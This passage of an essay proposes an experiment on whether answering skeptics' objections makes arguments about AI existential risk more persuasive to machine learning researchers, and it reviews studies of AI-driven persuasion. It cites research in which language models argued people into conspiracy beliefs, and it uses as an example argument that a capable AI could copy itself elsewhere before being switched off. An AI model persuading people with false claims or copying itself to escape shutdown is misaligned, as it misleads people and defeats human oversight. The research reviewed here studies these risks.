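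Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested a further kind of tailoring on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. The AI always answered the person's specific claim. For some people, the researchers also tailored the arguments to their values, which made no detectable difference. Both versions reduced belief more than simply telling people the claim was wrong.

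The strongest evidence against tailoring comes from two preregistered experiments by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 people) or on what schools should teach (1,819 people). Participants received one of four treatments, or were in a control group:

- a single general message
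- a single message written for someone with their personal traits and political views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds

Most of the treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message. The researchers had expected each treatment to work better than the one before it, but the fourth was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points between treatments, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably small.

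The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because Argyle and colleagues tailored messages to people's personal characteristics, while Costello and colleagues responded to what people had said. Knowing that a reader is a 35-year-old engineer doesn't tell a writer which objection that reader holds. The third treatment comes closest to testing whether it helps to answer people's own objections, since participants could raise theirs and get a reply, but it did no better than a message written for everyone. However, opinions about immigration depend partly on values, so the AI may have had no decisive fact to offer. Conspiracy theories rest on factual claims, which the AI could often show were false. AI risk seems to fall between the two, because a writer can cite evidence about what agents do today, but nobody can yet check what far more capable ones will do.

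Answering a list of common objections may have much of the persuasive effect of a conversation. In an experiment on genetically modified food, people who received good rebuttals of the most common arguments against it became much more favorable toward it, whether they saw all the rebuttals at once or used a chatbot to pick the relevant ones. Interviews and surveys have already produced a list of common objections for machine learning researchers. A writer could update it by asking a few of the intended readers what they think is wrong with the case for AI risk. Their answers would also show whether they still raise last year's objections.

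A rebuttal that persuades readers can still be wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had language models argue either for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models raised belief as well as lowering it, and participants rated the ones that promoted conspiracies as more informative. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. A writer could apply the same rule by asking a skeptic to check each factual claim in a rebuttal and removing those that fail. If the rebuttal then stops persuading readers, its effect depended on false claims.

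## An experiment that would answer the question

Nobody appears to have given machine learning researchers the same argument about AI risk in one-sided and two-sided forms and compared their reactions. The experiment would be fairly ordinary, since thousands of AI researchers already answer surveys about the future of AI and the texts would take only a few minutes to read. The hard parts are writing texts that differ only in whether they include skeptics' objections, and recruiting enough researchers to detect what may be a small effect.

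### Five groups of readers

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. Four groups would read a short case for AI existential risk, and the fifth, a control group, would read something unrelated, such as a history of a programming language.

| Group | Objection | Reason that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | No | No |
| Nonrefutational | Yes | No |
| Refutational | Yes | Yes |
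| Length-matched one-sided | No | Yes |
| Control | – | – |

The experiment needs the length-matched text because a rebuttal usually gives readers a new reason to worry. In the refutational text, the writer might mention the objection that we can always turn an AI off, and reply that a capable system could copy itself elsewhere first. In the length-matched text, the writer would leave out the objection, present the point about copying as one more argument for the risk, and add a sentence of background to match the length. If both texts persuade equally well, the benefit of the refutational text comes from the new reason, not from openness about the objection.

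The separation isn't perfect, because a reader who learns that a system might copy itself before anyone can switch it off may think of the off switch anyway. The writer could use an unrelated reason instead, but then one text might do better only because its reason was stronger. Using the same reason in both texts seems like the smaller problem.

The control group shows how much answers change when people simply answer the same question twice, and therefore whether the other texts persuaded anyone. In the AI Impacts polls, a paragraph about music changed people's answers about as much as some arguments about extinction did.

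### What has to stay the same

The readings in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* differed in author, topic and style. In this experiment, all four texts about AI risk would carry the same author's name and have identical main passages. The added sentences could still differ in tone. Writers often become more modest when they discuss an objection, and readers might respond to the modesty instead of the objection. A few engineers could rate the added sentences for confidence and politeness beforehand, and the writer could revise them until the ratings matched.

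Describing the author the same way to every reader would limit the result, because an essay by a safety researcher may work differently from one by a former skeptic. The experimenters could randomly vary the description within every group to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the message's form.

### What participants think and know beforehand

The experimenters need to know each participant's prior opinion, because if a two-sided text helps with skeptics and hurts with people who are already worried, the average effect across both groups could be close to zero. They can't assume that technical readers are skeptics. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

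They also need to know which objections participants have already heard, since Weston's students responded worst when a message introduced an objection that was new to them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its regular survey of AI researchers includes a question on how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five answers from "very little" to "a great deal". That would help, but someone can think a lot about the subject without having met a particular objection. Participants could first write down the best arguments they know against worrying about AI, then read a list of objections and mark the ones they recognize. Including an invented objection would identify people who claim to recognize everything.

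These questions remind everyone of the objections, including people who are about to read a one-sided text. The experimenters should therefore ask the questions at least a week earlier, in a broader questionnaire about the future of AI, much as the Army's researchers did in 1945. This requires an extra session, and some participants won't come back for it.

### What to measure afterward

Right after reading the text, participants would say how much they agree that AI poses a serious existential risk and estimate its probability. They would then rate the author's competence, honesty and fairness, and name anything important that the text left out. When asked a similar question about the Army's program, soldiers named Russia as an omission.

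A minority of people with high probability estimates can have a large influence on the average. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers who answered an extinction question in 2023 gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Comparing odds instead of percentages would reduce this problem, because a move from 1% to 2% would count about as much as a move from 50% to 67%. The wording of the question also has to be identical each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave example odds of unlikely events.

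Three or four weeks later, everyone would answer the agreement question again, read a text by a skeptic, and answer once more. The answers before the skeptic's text would show how much of the effect had faded on its own, and the answers after it would show how much remained once people had read an opposing argument. Half the participants should read the objection from the first session and half a new one, because inoculation studies have had conflicting results on how well a refutation protects people against objections it didn't cover.

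### How many people

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. To work out how many people this takes, they convert the expected r into d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

Allen's average r of 0.076 for refutational messages gives a d of about 0.1524. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people in each group is

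2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ 0.1524² ≈ 676

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. If one in ten invited researchers takes part, comparing just two groups would take about 13,500 invitations.

Measuring agreement beforehand greatly reduces the number of people the experiment needs. Most of the variation in people's final answers exists before they read anything, and the first measurement lets analysts remove it. If the first and final answers correlate at 0.8, the first accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the final answers, so the experiment needs only 36% as many people, or about 243 per group. If the correlation is only 0.6, which is possible when a week or more separates the answers, it needs about 430 per group.

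| Comparison | Expected r | People per group | With a first measurement (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational and nonrefutational | 0.136 | 210 | 75 |
| Refutational and one-sided | 0.076 | 676 | 243 |
| Refutational and length-matched, if half the benefit comes from the added reason | 0.038 | 2,700 | 980 |

Comparing the refutational and length-matched texts is the real test of openness, and it may need the most participants. In most past experiments, the refutational message probably contained extra reasons as well as objections, so its average advantage of 0.076 may reflect both. Nobody knows how much each contributes, and the even split in the table is only an illustration.

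Checking whether prior opinion changes the effect also takes more people. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that a researcher who expects an effect in only one kind of audience needs a large enough sample of that audience, so including another kind doubles the total. Showing that two audiences differ takes even more people. Allen's averages for opposed and favorable audiences were 0.080 apart, and detecting that gap with an even split between skeptics and others would take about 880 people per group, even with the first measurement.

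Past experiments have rarely been this large. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a median sample of 161 across the studies they reviewed. Reliably detecting an r of 0.10 takes about 780 people, and by a rough calculation, an experiment with 161 would detect it only about one time in four. In Field's survey, 87 people continued past the reading, divided among four texts. With so few, the survey could reliably detect only a d of about 0.85 or more, which is roughly the difference between 70 of 100 readers agreeing after one text and 30 after another. Using the answers from before the reading might have lowered this threshold to about 0.5, still more than three times the effect that Allen's average would predict.

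### How many texts

These numbers apply only to the texts that participants read. If a refutational text loses because its rebuttal is clumsy, testing it on another 10,000 readers won't show how a better rebuttal would do. To learn about refutational messages in general, the experimenters need several sets of texts, each with its own argument and objection written in all four forms.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval implies that the true effect varies between studies by about 0.28 in d. Some of this must come from differences in topic and audience, which the experiment would hold fixed. Suppose that half of it, 0.14, remains between one set of texts and the next. With *k* sets and *n* people per group, the uncertainty in the average effect, expressed as a variance, is then

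0.14² ÷ k + 0.72 ÷ n

where 0.72 is twice the 36% of variance that remains after the first measurement. For 80% power to detect Allen's average effect, the total has to be about 0.003 or less.

| Sets of texts | People per group |
|---|---|
| 6 | No number is enough |
| 8 | 1,400 |
| 12 | 540 |
| 16 | 415 |
| 20 | 365 |

With only six sets, chance differences between the texts would create too much uncertainty. Sixteen is a reasonable target, and Allen and several colleagues used 17 messages in their 1990 experiment. Sixteen separate objections might be hard to find, but several writers could each answer the most common ones. Sets that share an objection would provide somewhat less evidence than independent sets, because an objection with no good answer would weaken every set that used it.

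### Whether enough researchers would take part

There are enough machine learning researchers to invite. NeurIPS (2025), one of the field's largest conferences, had 21,575 submissions, 5,290 accepted papers and 21,921 technical reviewers. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses of people who had published at six venues, including NeurIPS, and 18,459 of the addresses worked.

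The response rate is harder to predict. AI Impacts got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the number of respondents in its 2024 round. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but AI Impacts puts their response rate at only 4%, which implies that they contacted around 100,000 people. Two other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite had response rates of about 20% and 5%.

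If 2,650 people finished the experiment, as many as finished AI Impacts' survey in 2023, each of the five groups would have 530 people. With 16 independent sets of texts and a good first measurement, the experiment would have about an 85% chance of detecting an effect as large as Allen's average. If a fifth of the participants didn't return for the reading, the chance would still be about 80%. But if openness accounts for only half of the effect, the chance of detecting that half would be only about one in three, even with all 530 people in each group.

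With a 4% response rate, the same list of addresses would yield about 140 people per group. That would be enough to compare answered with unanswered objections, at least for the texts in the experiment, but too few to test openness on its own. In that case, the experimenters could drop the nonrefutational group, because the main question it would test is the one best answered by existing research.

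AI Impacts paid about 2,000 people $50 each, and found that payment increased participation. At that rate, paying 2,650 people would cost about $130,000 per session. Inviting fewer researchers and offering each of them more might bring in some who would otherwise ignore the email.

### People who decline, drop out or guess the purpose

The experiment assigns people to texts at random only after they agree to take part, so researchers who ignore the invitation don't bias the comparison between groups. But their absence limits whom the results describe. If committed skeptics stay away, the experiment will mostly miss the readers two-sided messages are meant for. AI Impacts reduced this problem by describing its topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little about advanced AI gave a median estimate of extinction risk of 5%, the same as for all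 respondents, so people already preoccupied with the risk did not raise the overall median.

People who quit after seeing their text are a more serious problem. If half of the 100 readers in each group agree, but ten skeptics find the one-sided text irritating and leave, 50 of the remaining 90 in that group agree, or 56%. The one-sided text then appears to persuade six more readers in every hundred, when it only drove some away. This false advantage is nearly as large as the real effect the experiment is designed to detect. The experimenters should ask people who stop reading to answer the final questions anyway, pay them to do it, and report how many left each group. In the AI Impacts survey, 95% of those who started in 2023 finished, but only 73% did in 2022.

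Machine learning researchers who read a warning about AI and then rate its author may also guess that the experiment is testing persuasion. They may then resist the message or give the answers they think the experimenters want. If both groups react in the same way, the comparison is still valid, but a one-sided text may look more like propaganda and provoke more resistance. Some of that resistance would also occur outside the experiment, since readers of real essays notice when someone is trying to persuade them. The experimenters could present the task as a test of how clearly scientists write for one another, ask participants at the end what they thought it was about, and explain the real purpose after the last session. Colleagues who compared their texts would discover that purpose, so each session should stay open for only a week or two.

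### Who should write the objections

A writer who is worried about AI risk may unintentionally choose objections that are easy to answer. Objections written by skeptics will be authentic, but they might be so long or sharply worded that the two-sided texts differ in tone from the others. As a compromise, skeptics could supply each objection in a sentence or two, the writer could edit it for length and tone, and the skeptic could approve the final wording. The skeptics should include working engineers as well as public figures, because the public figures' favorite arguments may not be the common ones.

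Skeptics should check the rebuttals for factual mistakes but shouldn't have a veto over them, because they might reject any answer that works. They should also write the attack text for the later session, since withstanding an attack written by someone who wants it to fail would prove little. Both sides should agree in advance on which comparisons matter most and what results would count against each side. Otherwise, with five groups and several outcomes, someone will be able to find a favorable difference.

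This procedure tests two-sided messages close to their best, so if they fail here, a writer working alone can hardly expect to do better. An essay that caricatures the objections might still fail even if the messages in this test succeed.

### What each result would mean

| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| The refutational text persuades more than both one-sided texts | Answering skeptics openly has a benefit beyond the added reason |
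| The refutational and length-matched texts tie, and both beat the short one-sided text | The added reason persuades, and openness makes little difference |
| The length-matched text persuades more than the refutational text | Objections raise doubts that the answers don't remove |
| The nonrefutational text raises credibility but lowers agreement | Admitting an objection earns trust but costs more belief than the trust brings in |
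| Agreement is equal at first, but refutational readers hold their opinion better after the skeptic's text | The benefit of answering objections is mainly resistance |

Several of these could be true at once for different readers. If the refutational text does better with people who already knew the objection and worse with people who didn't, familiarity with the objection would be a better guide than prior opinion, and a writer would need to find out what the intended readers have heard. If skeptics rate its author as fairer but agree no more than before, technical readers would resemble the skeptics of nuclear power in Kerr and colleagues' experiment.

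A tie would also be informative if the experiment were large enough. With 530 people per group and 16 sets of texts, a difference of zero would have a margin of about 0.05 in r on either side. Openness about objections would then be unlikely to gain or lose more than about five readers in every hundred, and a writer could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as honesty or length. But if readers of all four texts agreed no more than the control group, a tie would mean little, because none of the texts would have shown a persuasive effect. The experimenters would need a better argument to test whether adding objections helps.
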